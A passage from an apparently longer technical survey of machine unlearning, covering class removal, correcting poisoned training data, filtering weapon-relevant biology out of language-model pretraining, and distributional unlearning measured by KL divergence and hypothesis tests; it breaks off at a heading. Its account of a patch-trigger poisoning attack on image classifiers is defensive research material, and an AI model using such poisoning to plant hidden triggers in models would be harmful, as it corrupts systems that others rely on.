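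A model retrained without any example of a concept can still classify some examples of it correctly, so zero accuracy is not always the right target for unlearning. CIFAR-20 sorts 100 kinds of object into 20 broad classes, and *Remaining-data-free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (2024) reports the effect of removing only the lamps from the training data. The original model put 74.2% of lamps in the right broad class, and the retrained model put 11.3% there, compared with 5% for random guessing. One of the tested unlearning methods left 15%, which is closer to the retrained model's result than zero would be. *NOVO* (2025) suggests that the retrained model still gets some lamps right because similar kinds of object remain in the same broad class.

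Even when zero is the correct accuracy on a removed class, we learn little from it about how the model behaves. A model retrained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles never answers "automobile", so its accuracy on them is zero. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) found in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* that it mostly classifies them as trucks rather than choosing labels at random.

To test this, they trained a small classifier for each remaining class to separate that class's images from the others, using only the score the model gives to that class. They then measured how many images of the forgotten class it accepted. When the forgotten class was automobiles, the truck classifier for the retrained models accepted 90% of them. Across CIFAR-10, the average rate for the most similar class was 95% for retrained models and 85% for plain fine-tuning, but only about 10% for two well-known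 unlearning methods, SalUn and SCRUB. All of these had zero accuracy on the forgotten class, yet an observer who knows how retrained models behave could easily tell that SalUn's model had once seen it.

The remedy that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose is to imitate the errors. They take the original model's probabilities p(y) for an image of the forgotten class, drop that class, and fine-tune the model towards

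q(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(β·s_y),

where s_y measures how similar class y is to the forgotten one and β sets how much similarity counts. Suppose the original model gives an automobile picture probabilities of 0.90 for automobile, 0.06 for truck, 0.03 for ship and 0.01 for cat. Dropping the first and rescaling gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With similarities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and β = 10 as in their experiments, the targets become about 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01, so the model learns to say "truck".

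This brought the average rate to 96%, almost the same as that of the retrained models. But a stronger attack could still tell the fine-tuned models from retrained ones 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they were indistinguishable. The method doesn't meet the definition because it matches only one feature of the retrained models, and the definition requires matching all of them.

Newer evaluations at least use the retrained model as the target. *UnAct* (2026), for instance, scores a method by how much its accuracies on the retained and forgotten classes differ from the retrained model's. This penalises overshooting, but the two accuracies don't show whether the model now classifies automobiles as trucks or as frogs.

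### When developers find only part of the corrupted data

In class unlearning, identifying all of C is easy because the examples are labelled. It is hard when a developer discovers that someone has tampered with the training data but can find only some of the altered examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) named and formalised this problem two years before Triantafillou and colleagues stated the general definition.

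Here C is the set of corrupted examples, F is the part the developer has found, and α = |F|/|C| is the fraction found. Goel and colleagues assume that F is a uniform random sample of C, as it would be if the developer had carefully checked a random part of the dataset. They score a method by its accuracy on the inputs the corruption affects, judged by the true labels, and its accuracy on everything else. The ideal is again A(D∖C).

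The researchers tested two kinds of corruption on image classifiers. In the first, an attacker adds a small patch of white pixels to 1% of the training images and labels them all as class zero, so the model learns to predict class zero for any image with the patch. In the second, half the images in each of two classes carry the other class's label, for example cats labelled as dogs and dogs as cats. They varied α from 0.1 to 1 and compared five methods, including retraining from scratch without F.

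Retraining had no effect on the poisoned-patch attack when the developer knew of fewer than 80% of the poisoned images. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives 500 poisoned images, and the 100 that remain after the developer finds 80% are enough to keep the attack working. Against the swapped labels, retraining worked steadily better as α rose.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter far more for F than for the rest of the data, did much better against the patch. It restored accuracy on the affected images when the developer had found only 10% of them. In the patch test, however, it lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by almost nine percentage points, and it had no effect on the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to where the network stores each corruption. With the patch, some weights were up to about 800 times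 as important for F as for the other data. With swapped labels, the highest ratio was below 200, so there was no small group of weights to shrink.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account, in which the damage done by a missed example depends on the "regularity" of the corruption, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. A missed example with a randomly wrong label teaches the model only that label, but if every corrupted image has the same patch, a few missed ones teach the whole pattern again. A concept is about as regular as data can be, so we should expect a model to relearn it from small traces left in the data.

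The unlearning method REM adds spare neurons to the trained network and removes the known corruption from the original ones. It then continues training on all the data, sending every known corrupted example through the same group of spare neurons. This is intended to concentrate the corruption in those neurons, including corruption from examples nobody has found, so that deleting them removes it. In a run where the developer knew of half the poisoned images, the original neurons predicted the class linked to the poison patch 99% of the time before REM and about 10% afterwards, which is chance level for ten classes.

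The table gives averages over three kinds of corruption (random labels, swapped classes and the patch) and ten values of α, with 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images. "Healed" is the percentage of corrupted images that the model classifies correctly, and the last column is the product of the two accuracies.

| Method | Healed | Accuracy on clean images | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 |
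| NPO | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 |
| Retraining without F | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 |
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 |

Retraining without F is perfect example-level unlearning, but it restores correct predictions on barely half the corrupted images. This is good evidence that the two goals differ in practice, and that an algorithm can generalise beyond its forget set. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) works without any of the original training data. It uses a small set of similarly corrupted examples to estimate the direction in which the corruption moved the weights, then moves them back.

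These successes may not carry over to concepts like virology. Corrupted labels contradict the rest of the data, so further training on clean images moves the model towards the right answers, but nothing in an ordinary dataset contradicts virology. The experiments also measure accuracy, not closeness to A(D∖C), and a model could give the right answers while differing from the reference in other ways. There is also no known rule for how large F has to be. Goel and colleagues point out that existing lower bounds in learning theory may make the task impossible when F is small and the corruption is hard to detect. Their poisoned set had at most 500 images of 3,072 numbers each.

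### Leaving the concept out of pre-training

Another option is to train A(D∖C) directly instead of approximating it. Researchers have recently done this for language models by removing a concept from the pre-training data, which requires finding C among hundreds of millions of documents.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology that could help someone make a weapon out of the training data. They compiled a list of technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their stronger filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for the final phase. A weaker filter also applied a classifier to the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those it judged harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

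Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-option virology test, so a model could do well without knowing any virology. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version that scores each answer separately, so that a model cannot compare them. The filtered models performed at chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

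The filtered models only approximate A(D∖C), because filters remove some harmless documents and miss some of the target material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the target documents at a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Filters also miss small amounts of material about a concept inside other documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

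Rathi and Radford address both errors by filtering single tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier marks the medical tokens, which are then either left in the input without training the model to predict them or replaced with a placeholder. With placeholders, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent was about a 30th. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology.

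All of these filters treat an example that the classifier misses as ordinary data, so the model learns from it in full. Selective gradient masking, the method of Shilov and colleagues, is meant to limit that damage. Before training, they set aside a small part of the network for the concept. Training then depends on how the classifier has labelled each example:

- When an example is labelled as carrying the concept, the whole network processes it, but only the reserved part learns from it.
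- When an example is labelled as free of the concept, the reserved part is switched off and the rest learns.
- When the label is uncertain, the whole network learns as usual.

The hope is that once the reserved weights have specialised in the concept during training, unlabelled examples of it will mostly update those weights too. The reserved weights are set to zero after training.

The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the concept, a rare case in which the experimenters know C exactly. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) lacked a label, the final model had learned roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. With 1% unlabelled, the final model's error on Spanish almost matched that of a model trained on no Spanish at all, though it was slightly worse at English.

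In a second test, on Wikipedia articles with biology as the concept, the masked model did worse on biology than a model trained without the biology articles. It also did worse than a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles. The penalty for masking was equivalent to about 5% of the training compute. Shilov and colleagues count the higher error as better removal. They may be right, since articles on other subjects contain some biology. But nobody knows the full concept set here, or therefore the reference model's error, so masking could also have raised the error above that reference. The models were small, with at most 254 million parameters.

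In the newest work in this line, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each concept its own removable module, so that one training run yields a model with any combination of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They measure knowledge by a compute ratio, the fraction of its training an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. With half the labels missing, the ratio on subjects the model was supposed to lack was 0.85 for a filtered model and 0.60 for the modular model.

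### What the filtered models could still do

Even with perfect labels, the compute ratio on a missing subject is well above zero. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, a small model that had never trained on stories about deadlines predicted them as well as the unfiltered model had after 65% of its training. Predicting a children's story mostly requires ordinary English, which a model can learn from the other stories. The ratio fell as the researchers scaled models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, presumably because larger models gain more from knowledge specific to the subject. How well a reference model performs on a missing concept therefore depends on its size and on the measure, and a test of prediction error on small models will make removal look less effective than it is.

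Filtering a concept out of the training data can also leave it easy to detect inside the model. Rathi and Radford found that a simple classifier reading their filtered models' internal states separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as with an unfiltered model. The classifier did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that the internal states mainly reflect that a token is unfamiliar. That was enough to train the models to refuse medical questions, which is useful for a developer. The models with placeholders refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests.

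The most important ability that remains is using information about the concept when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues built a set of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, though they were also hard to retrain on the missing biology, as the later section on recovery discusses. Circuit breaking, a different safeguard applied after training that disrupts a model's internal activations on harmful text, did stop models from using the abstract.

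A developer worried about weapons would prefer a model that cannot understand a paper on dangerous biology even when given one. The full-concept-set definition counts this as an error because the model differs from the reference model, which was never trained on the dangerous biology but can still understand a paper about it.

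## Moving the data away from an unwanted distribution

Someone who wants to remove a concept often can't list every training example that carries it, but may be able to describe the kind of material they don't want. A chatbot developer, for instance, might want training data that looks less like a hate forum but still looks like ordinary conversation. *Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) gives a definition in which the thing to be unlearned is a probability distribution. A revised version appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 as *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*.

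### Two conditions on the data

The definition involves three distributions. The unwanted distribution p₁ produces the examples that the operator wants gone, the retained distribution p₂ produces the ones to keep, and p is the distribution of the training data after editing. The edited data satisfy (α, ε)-distributional unlearning if

KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε.

To meet the removal and preservation conditions, p must predict unwanted examples badly and retained examples well, so an operator wants a large α and a small ε. Here ε limits a divergence, so it is unrelated to the ε of (ε, δ)-unlearning. Likewise, α is no longer the fraction of corrupted examples that a developer has found.

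The definition does not refer to a trained model or a retrained reference model. Any edit to the data is acceptable if the result meets both conditions. The operator then trains a model on the edited data.

### The best possible trade-off

Allouah and colleagues determine exactly which pairs of α and ε an operator can achieve when the distributions are normal with the same standard deviation σ. The square root of the KL divergence between two such distributions is the distance between their means, measured in units of σ√2. Let D = KL(p₁‖p₂), so that p₁ and p₂ are √D apart. The removal condition requires p to be at least √α away from p₁, and the operator wants p as close to p₂ as this allows.

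If α is at most D, then p₂ is already far enough from p₁. The operator can set p = p₂ and get ε = 0. If α is larger than D, then p has to lie beyond p₂, on the side away from p₁. The closest permitted point is √α from p₁ and therefore √α − √D from p₂. Squaring this distance gives the frontier:

ε = (√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))², for α ≥ KL(p₁‖p₂).

The curve starts at α = D because setting p = p₂ achieves this level of removal with perfect preservation. A distribution with a smaller α is worse on removal and no better on preservation.

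This starting point corresponds to the previous section's standard, under which the training data contain nothing from the full concept set. Points further along the curve require data that resemble p₁ even less than p₂ does. A developer worried about weapons might want that, since a model trained without virology data can still learn some virology from neighbouring subjects. The extra removal requires only a small ε at first. With D = 4.5, raising α from 4.5 to 5 requires an ε of 0.013, while raising it to 8 requires 0.5.

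The formula also holds for bell curves in many dimensions if they share a covariance and distances are rescaled by it. Allouah and colleagues extend the analysis to exponential families, a large class of distributions that includes bell curves and the Poisson distributions used for counts. The best p again lies beyond p₂, but the ε for a given α can differ. For Poisson distributions with means of 1 and 3, D is 0.90. Moving p to a mean of 4 gives α = 1.61 and ε = 0.137, whereas the bell-curve formula would give ε = 0.103 for the same α.

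### A worked example with 2,000 samples

Write N(μ, 1) for a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Let p₁ = N(0, 1) and p₂ = N(3, 1), so that D = 3²/2 = 4.5. The operator has 1,000 samples from each and fits a single bell curve of standard deviation 1 to all of them, which amounts to computing their average. (The figures below ignore random variation in the samples.)

Before any deletion, the average is 1.5, halfway between the two means. If the operator deletes 800 unwanted samples at random, the remaining 200 still average 0, and the overall average becomes (200 × 0 + 1,000 × 3)/1,200 = 2.5.

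If the operator instead deletes the 800 unwanted samples farthest from p₂, the remaining 200 are the top fifth of the unwanted bell curve. They all lie above 0.84 and average 1.40, so they lower the overall average less, to (200 × 1.40 + 1,000 × 3)/1,200 ≈ 2.73.

| Unwanted samples deleted | Fitted mean | Removal, KL(p₁‖p) | Preservation, KL(p₂‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
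| 800 at random | 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.125 |
| 800 farthest from p₂ | 2.73 | 3.74 | 0.036 |
| All 1,000 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |

Random deletion would have to remove about 902 samples to match the third row.

Deleting more unwanted samples improves both divergences, so removal and preservation don't conflict in this example. The fitted mean stays between 0 and 3, where its distances to the two means always add up to √D. The two goals would conflict only if the fitted mean moved past 3, and deleting unwanted samples cannot move it noticeably past that point. To move along the frontier, the operator would have to delete retained samples too, or add new data. The only trade-off is between the quality of the result and the number of deletions.

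A single bell curve also describes these data poorly, because they have two humps before deletion. Applying the definition to the actual mixture of samples gives quite different removal values: about 0.53 with no deletion, 1.39 after random deletion and 4.47 after selective deletion. By this measure, selective deletion has almost the full effect of removing everything, while random deletion has less than a third of it.

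Random deletion does badly because it only thins out the unwanted samples. If they make up a share w of the edited data, then p(x) is at least w·p₁(x) everywhere, and so

KL(p₁‖p) ≤ ln(1/w).

With 200 unwanted samples among 1,200, the limit is ln 6, or 1.79, well below the fitted curve's 3.125. Selective deletion can exceed this limit because it leaves no unwanted samples below 0.84, where most of p₁ lies.

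An operator can exploit this feature of KL divergence. Suppose 1% of the posts on a hate forum contain a slur that appears nowhere else in the data. Deleting only those posts gives the slur a probability of zero under p, which makes KL(p₁‖p) infinite. The removal condition then holds for every α, although 99% of the unwanted posts remain. This can't happen under the bell-curve assumption, because a bell curve gives every value some probability, but it can happen with real text. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) replaces the two divergences with the error rates of a statistical test, and deleting only the posts with the slur would hardly change those rates.

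### How many samples have to go

Allouah and colleagues prove guarantees for both deletion rules, assuming normal distributions with equal variance. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of unwanted and retained samples, f the number of unwanted samples deleted, and r = (n₁ − f)/n₂ the number of unwanted samples left per retained sample. The guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the samples, and the term L = ln(4/δ)/n₂ accounts for sampling error.

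Deleting f unwanted samples at random gives

α ≥ (½ − 3r²)D − (3/2)(1 + r)L and ε ≤ 3r²D + 3(1 + r)L.

The selective rule computes the average of the retained samples and deletes the f unwanted samples farthest from it. This gives

α ≥ ½D − ½r²u² − L and ε ≤ r²u² + 2L.

Here u is a radius around the mean of p₂, in units of σ. It is just large enough for a draw from p₁ to fall within it with probability 1 − f/n₁ + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n₁)), which is the share of unwanted samples kept plus a margin for error. Deleting more samples makes u smaller, so the unwanted samples that remain do less harm, both because there are fewer of them and because they lie closer to p₂.

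In the worked example with δ = 0.05, random deletion of 800 samples guarantees α ≥ 1.70 and ε ≤ 0.56, while selective deletion guarantees α ≥ 2.14 and ε ≤ 0.22. These bounds are loose. Even when the operator deletes every unwanted sample, the guaranteed α never exceeds D/2, although the true value is about D. The factor of two comes from a crude step in the proof.

The guarantees also show how many unwanted samples can stay for a given ε. Leaving out the sampling terms, the preservation bound for random deletion allows

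n₂ · √(ε/(3D))

of them. For selective deletion, u shrinks in proportion to the number kept once that number is small, so r²u² falls with its fourth power. The allowance becomes

√(n₁n₂) · (ε/(2π))^(1/4) · e^(−D/2).

The allowance thus depends on the square root of ε for random deletion and on its fourth root for selective deletion. If ε is 0.0001, the square root is 0.01 and the fourth root is 0.1. This is the sense in which the paper calls selection quadratically more efficient. (The text of the July 2025 version attaches the two rates to the wrong rules, though its table has them right.)

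The factor e^(−D/2) shrinks the advantage of selective deletion as the two domains move apart. With D = 4.5 and ε = 0.01, the formulas allow about 27 examples per thousand to remain under random deletion, but only 21 under selective deletion. The simplified guarantee therefore no longer shows that selective deletion is better, although it isn't worse in this case.

Selective deletion has a large advantage when the distributions overlap heavily. Suppose p₂ is N(0.5, 1) instead, and the operator has equal, very large numbers of samples from each distribution and wants ε = 0.001. An exact calculation shows that random deletion must remove about 90% of the unwanted samples, while selective deletion must remove about 42%. The unwanted samples that remain after selective deletion cluster around 0.5, so they hardly move the average however many there are.

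These are also the cases with the least to remove. For N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1), D is only 0.125, and someone guessing which distribution a single sample came from would be right just 60% of the time. Deleting every unwanted sample changes data like these very little, so achieving half of that change with a few deletions is not very impressive.

### Tests on bell curves, comments, spam and cats

The experiments measure what percentage of the unwanted examples each rule must delete to reach a halfway target. For bell curves, the target is half the removal that complete deletion would give. For the other datasets, it is half of the retrained classifier's original score on the unwanted domain.

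| Data | Unwanted examples | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, means 0.5 apart | Samples from N(0, 1) | 65% | 18% |
| Bell curves, means 5 apart | Samples from N(0, 1) | 65% | 50% |
| Jigsaw online comments | Comments with profanities | 100% | 85% |
| SMS messages | Spam | 90% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Cats | 80% | 50% |

The bell-curve results roughly match the theory's predictions. With unlimited data, random deletion would need to remove 59% at either distance, while selective deletion would need to remove about 13% for the close pair and 47% for the distant one.

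The conference version summarises these results as 15% to 82% less deletion than complete removal. This comparison overstates the benefit of selection, because achieving half of an effect usually takes less deletion than achieving all of it. Even random deletion removes 35% less than complete removal in the bell-curve tests. The July 2025 version instead compared selection with random deletion. By that comparison, the table shows 15% to 72% less deletion, and only the close pair of bell curves exceeds 40%. The selective column also reports the best result from several scoring rules on each dataset, an advantage that random deletion doesn't have.

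Instead of distance on a line, those scoring rules use the distance between a small neural network's internal features for photographs, adjusted for how much each feature varies, and a comparison of weighted word counts for text. The simplest score is an example's distance to the average retained example. A second score subtracts the example's distance to the average unwanted example, which favours examples that are unlike the retained data and typical of the unwanted data. The second score did best on all three real datasets.

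In the CIFAR-10 test, the researchers deleted some of the cat images, retrained the network and repeated this with 30 random seeds. Accuracy on the other nine classes varied by less than three percentage points. This is decent evidence that some cat images contribute more than others to a network's ability to recognise cats. But a network that still recognises half as many cats as before hasn't forgotten the class, and the halfway target gives little indication of how many deletions a thorough removal would take.

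The SMS dataset has 5,574 messages, 13.4% of them spam. After selective deletion removed 70% of the spam, the classifier caught less than 60% of spam messages. Random deletion had to remove nearly 90% of the spam to have the same effect. Performance on ordinary messages barely changed until the last of the spam was deleted.

The Jigsaw test is meant to be the hard case. Its classifier detects toxic comments, and the unwanted domain consists of the 8.6% of comments that contain any of five profanities. These comments also help the classifier recognise toxicity in comments without profanities. Deleting all of them sharply reduced its score on the retained comments, and Allouah and colleagues conclude that complete deletion is not the best choice when domains are intertwined. The bell-curve model does not capture this effect, because its unwanted samples provide no useful information about p₂.

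However, the procedure makes this result hard to interpret. After each deletion, the researchers also cut the retained comments to five times the number of profane comments left. If they deleted 80% of the profane comments, the retained training comments also shrank by 80%. Random deletion therefore made the dataset smaller without changing its composition. Because p and KL(p₁‖p) stayed the same, random deletion achieved no removal in the sense of the definition. Unsurprisingly, it had to reach 100% to hit the target. At complete deletion, the rule as written would leave no training data, so the researchers must have handled that case differently. The drop on retained comments may partly reflect a smaller training set.

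### Using selection with other unlearning methods

Deleting fewer examples saves little computation when the operator retrains from scratch, because retraining takes most of the computation. It matters more for approximate methods, which usually need more computation as the forget set grows. Allouah and colleagues therefore also used selection to choose forget sets for three such methods. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10's cat images that the forget set had to include to lower accuracy on cats to 20%.

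| Unlearning method | Random | Most typical cats first | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Fine-tuning on the retained data | 98 | 98 | 88 |
| NegGrad+ | 88 | 85 | 70 |
| SalUn | 68 | 75 | 55 |

NegGrad+ raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retained data, and SalUn resets the weights that matter most for the forget set before fine-tuning. Selection helped every method. SalUn also needed fewer cats in the forget set than retraining did, so with the same forget set it must remove more than retraining does, which counts as overshooting by the example-level standard.

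On the close pair of bell curves, deleting the most typical examples of the unwanted domain first did slightly worse than random deletion: it had to delete 63%, compared with 61% for random deletion. When two distributions overlap, a typical unwanted sample looks much like a retained one, so deleting it changes little.

### What retraining guarantees about the model

The conditions constrain data, while the operator cares about the model trained on them. The link is a theorem about log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. Each example has an input x and an answer y. Let h be the best possible predictor for the edited data, h₁ the best for p₁ and h₂ the best for p₂, and write ℒ(h; q) for the expected log loss of h on data from q. Then

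ℒ(h; p₁) − ℒ(h₁; p₁) ≥ α − δ₁ and ℒ(h; p₂) − ℒ(h₂; p₂) ≤ ε − δ₂,

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the KL divergences from p₁ and p₂ to p when one looks only at the inputs. (They are unrelated to the δ of earlier definitions.)

The reason for subtracting δ₁ is the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits the total into a part for the inputs and a part for the answers:

KL(p₁‖p) = δ₁ + E_{x∼p₁}[KL(p₁(y|x)‖p(y|x))].

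The best predictor for the edited data is p(y|x), so its extra loss on the unwanted domain equals the second term. The model predicts only the answers, so differences between the inputs count towards α but do not affect this extra loss.

Suppose the inputs come from N(0, 1) in the unwanted domain and N(3, 1) in the retained one, but both domains assign answers by the same rule. After complete deletion, KL(p₁‖p) is 4.5. But δ₁ is also 4.5, so the guaranteed rise in loss is zero. The actual rise is also zero, because the rule that the best predictor learns from the retained domain works just as well on the unwanted one. The deletion is therefore large by the definition's measure, even though the model performs as well on the unwanted domain as it did before.

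A real model trained on inputs around 3 might well generalise badly to inputs around 0, but the theorem assumes a perfect learner. In the Jigsaw test, for example, whether a comment contains one of the five profanities depends only on its text, so complete deletion leaves whole regions of possible inputs empty. Both α and δ₁ are then infinite, and the guarantee is undefined. If the classifier then misses profane comments, it is because its training gave it too little information, which the theorem does not cover.

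The guarantee is much stronger when the domains have the same inputs but different answers. Suppose that, for every question, the correct answer is "yes" with probability 90% in the unwanted domain and 50% in the retained one. Then δ₁ = 0, and complete deletion raises the loss on the unwanted domain by the full divergence, 0.37 nats. Deliberately mislabelled data, like the swapped cats and dogs in the previous section, come closest to this case.

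A language model that generates whole documents has no separate input, so δ₁ is again zero and its loss rises by at least α. However, the limit ln(1/w) from the worked example applies to random deletion here as well. If unwanted documents still make up one in a million after the deletion, their loss can rise by at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats per document, which is only 0.014 nats per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. A perfect learner would recognise the unwanted domain from the opening words and then predict the rest as well as a specialist would. Actual models need many examples to learn a subject, which is why filtering virology out of the training data worked as well as it did for O'Brien and colleagues. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much an imperfect filter can achieve in practice.

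Subtracting δ₂ can only tighten the preservation bound, so the loss on retained data rises by at most ε for any pair of domains. However, the definition guarantees forgetting only when the domains differ in their answers.

### Labels, leftovers and the existing model

Unwanted material still has to be found, even when it is described as a distribution. The selective rule needs labelled samples from both domains, and Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that identifying them is a separate challenge. Their experiments use substitutes such as class labels and lists of keywords.

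Unwanted samples that a filter misses can distort both the fitted model and the estimate used to check it. Suppose that in the worked example a filter finds a random 800 of the 1,000 unwanted samples, and the operator deletes them all. The other 200 stay among the data labelled as retained, so the fitted mean is 2.5, just as after random deletion. The operator would also estimate the mean of p₂ as 2.5, and would therefore calculate ε as zero. Since every known unwanted sample would also be gone, the operator could not detect the mistake from these figures.

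Allouah and colleagues suggest that if a small part of the unwanted domain accounts for most of its influence, searching for that part might be enough. This is plausible because the selective rule targets the examples that look least like the retained data, which should also be the easiest to spot.

A bigger concern is that the rule leaves behind the unwanted examples that most resemble permitted ones, and resemblance is a poor guide to harm. A paper on making a virus more transmissible may read much like any other biology paper, so the rule would tend to keep it and delete crude threats. The rule also would not satisfy privacy law if the unwanted distribution consisted of posts by users who had asked for deletion, because users whose posts remained would have the same legal claim as before.

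The guarantee applies only to a model trained on the edited data, not to one that already exists. Concept erasure, by contrast, changes a trained model's internal representations directly. For a large language model, meeting the definition and benefiting from it therefore requires paying for a new training run. Approximate methods like SalUn avoid that cost but lose the theorem's guarantee.

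## Forgetting a distribution as a hypothesis test

In the worked example, random deletion gave a KL divergence of 3.125 from the unwanted distribution, a number few people could interpret. In May 2026, Aaradhya Pandey and Sanjeev Kulkarni's *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* proposed measuring distance by how often a statistical test would make mistakes. The goal is still to move the edited data p away from the unwanted distribution p₁ while keeping it close to the retained distribution p₂.

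### Two kinds of error

Suppose a tester sees one example and must decide whether it came from p or p₁. The tester assumes p unless good evidence favors p₁. A type I error is attributing an example from p to p₁, and a type II error is attributing an example from p₁ to p. A tester who demands stronger evidence makes fewer type I errors and more type II errors.

For each t between 0 and 1, the trade-off function T(p, p₁)(t) is the smallest type II error that any test can achieve while keeping its type I error at or below t. If the two distributions are identical, no test does better than random guessing, and T(p, p₁)(t) = 1 − t. If they don't overlap, the function is zero everywhere. The distributions are harder to tell apart when the function is higher.

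Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, built a definition of privacy on these functions. For two bell curves of equal width whose means are μ standard deviations apart, they give

T(t) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − t) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from N(0, 1) falls below x.

In the worked example, p₁ = N(0, 1) and p₂ = N(3, 1), and deleting 800 of the 1,000 unwanted samples at random gave the fitted curve p = N(2.5, 1). The best test of p against p₁ with a type I error of 5% attributes any value below 0.855 to p₁, and it misses about 20% of the draws from p₁. Distinguishing p from p₂ is much harder. At the same type I error, the best test attributes values above 4.145 to p₂ and misses about 87% of the draws from p₂, while guessing would miss 95%.

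The total variation distance summarises a trade-off function in one number, which is 1 minus the smallest achievable sum of the two errors. Between p and p₁ it is 0.79, because a threshold halfway between the means makes each error 10.6%. Between p and p₂ it is 0.20.

### The two conditions

An operator chooses two baselines, f_d for removal and f_c for preservation, each the trade-off function of some reference pair. The edited data satisfy (f_d, f_c)-distributional unlearning if, for every t from 0 to 1,

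T(p, p₁)(t) ≤ f_d(t) and T(p, p₂)(t) ≥ f_c(t).

So it must be at least as easy to distinguish the edited data from the unwanted distribution as to distinguish the members of the first reference pair, and at least as hard to distinguish the edited data from the retained distribution as to distinguish the members of the second pair.

Pandey and Kulkarni mostly use pairs of normal distributions as baselines, with N(0, 1) and N(α, 1) for removal and N(0, 1) and N(ε, 1) for preservation. α and ε are the distances between the means in standard deviations, not KL divergences. The fitted curve at 2.5 satisfies the removal condition for any α up to 2.5 and the preservation condition for any ε of at least 0.5.

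*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* applies the same functions to an unlearning algorithm's output.

In that 2025 paper, the tester sees a model and has to decide whether it came from unlearning or retraining, so the guarantee is about models, whereas Pandey and Kulkarni's is about data.

Both of their conditions concern a single example, but evidence accumulates quickly over many examples. Distinguishing two bell curves using n independent draws is as easy as distinguishing curves √n times as far apart using one draw. With 36 draws, a distance of 0.5 is equivalent to a distance of 3. Dong and colleagues regard 0.5 as reasonably private and 3 as basically non-private, because at 3 a tester can keep both error rates down to 7%. A small ε therefore makes individual posts look alike, but it does not hide the difference between two datasets of realistic size.

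### Why the KL conditions follow

Blackwell's theorem (1950) connects the two definitions. T(P, Q) lies at or below T(P′, Q′) everywhere if and only if a single randomised procedure can turn draws from P into draws from P′ and draws from Q into draws from Q′.

If the removal condition holds with a bell-curve baseline, then some procedure turns p into N(0, 1) and p₁ into N(α, 1). Processing data cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions, so

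KL(p₁‖p) ≥ KL(N(α, 1)‖N(0, 1)) = α²/2.

For preservation, the procedure goes in the opposite direction, from the reference pair to p and p₂, so KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε²/2. With α = 2.5 and ε = 0.5, the two bounds are 3.125 and 0.125, which equal the divergences in the worked example.

The same argument works for any measure of distance that processing cannot increase. For total variation, it gives a distance of at least 2Φ(α/2) − 1 between p and p₁ and at most 2Φ(ε/2) − 1 between p and p₂.

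The converse fails, because deleting only the forum posts with the unique slur, as in the previous section, makes the KL divergence infinite but barely helps a tester who sees one post.

### Combining several kinds of data

Pandey and Kulkarni prove that if a collection of text and a collection of images are edited separately and each meets its own pair of conditions, the combined data meet a combined pair. The baselines for the combined pair are the trade-off functions for seeing one draw of each kind. With Gaussian baselines, each combined distance is the square root of the sum of the squared separate distances. If the text achieves α = 2.5 and ε = 0.5, and the images achieve α = 2 and ε = 0.5, the combination achieves α = √(2.5² + 2²) ≈ 3.2 and ε ≈ 0.71. Both values increase as more kinds of data are added, which strengthens removal but weakens preservation.

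The rule assumes that the text and images are independent, which is unlikely if they come from the same posts. The combined figure can also hide a failure, because text with α = 3.2 gives the same total even when the operator has done nothing to the images.

### Which edited distributions are possible

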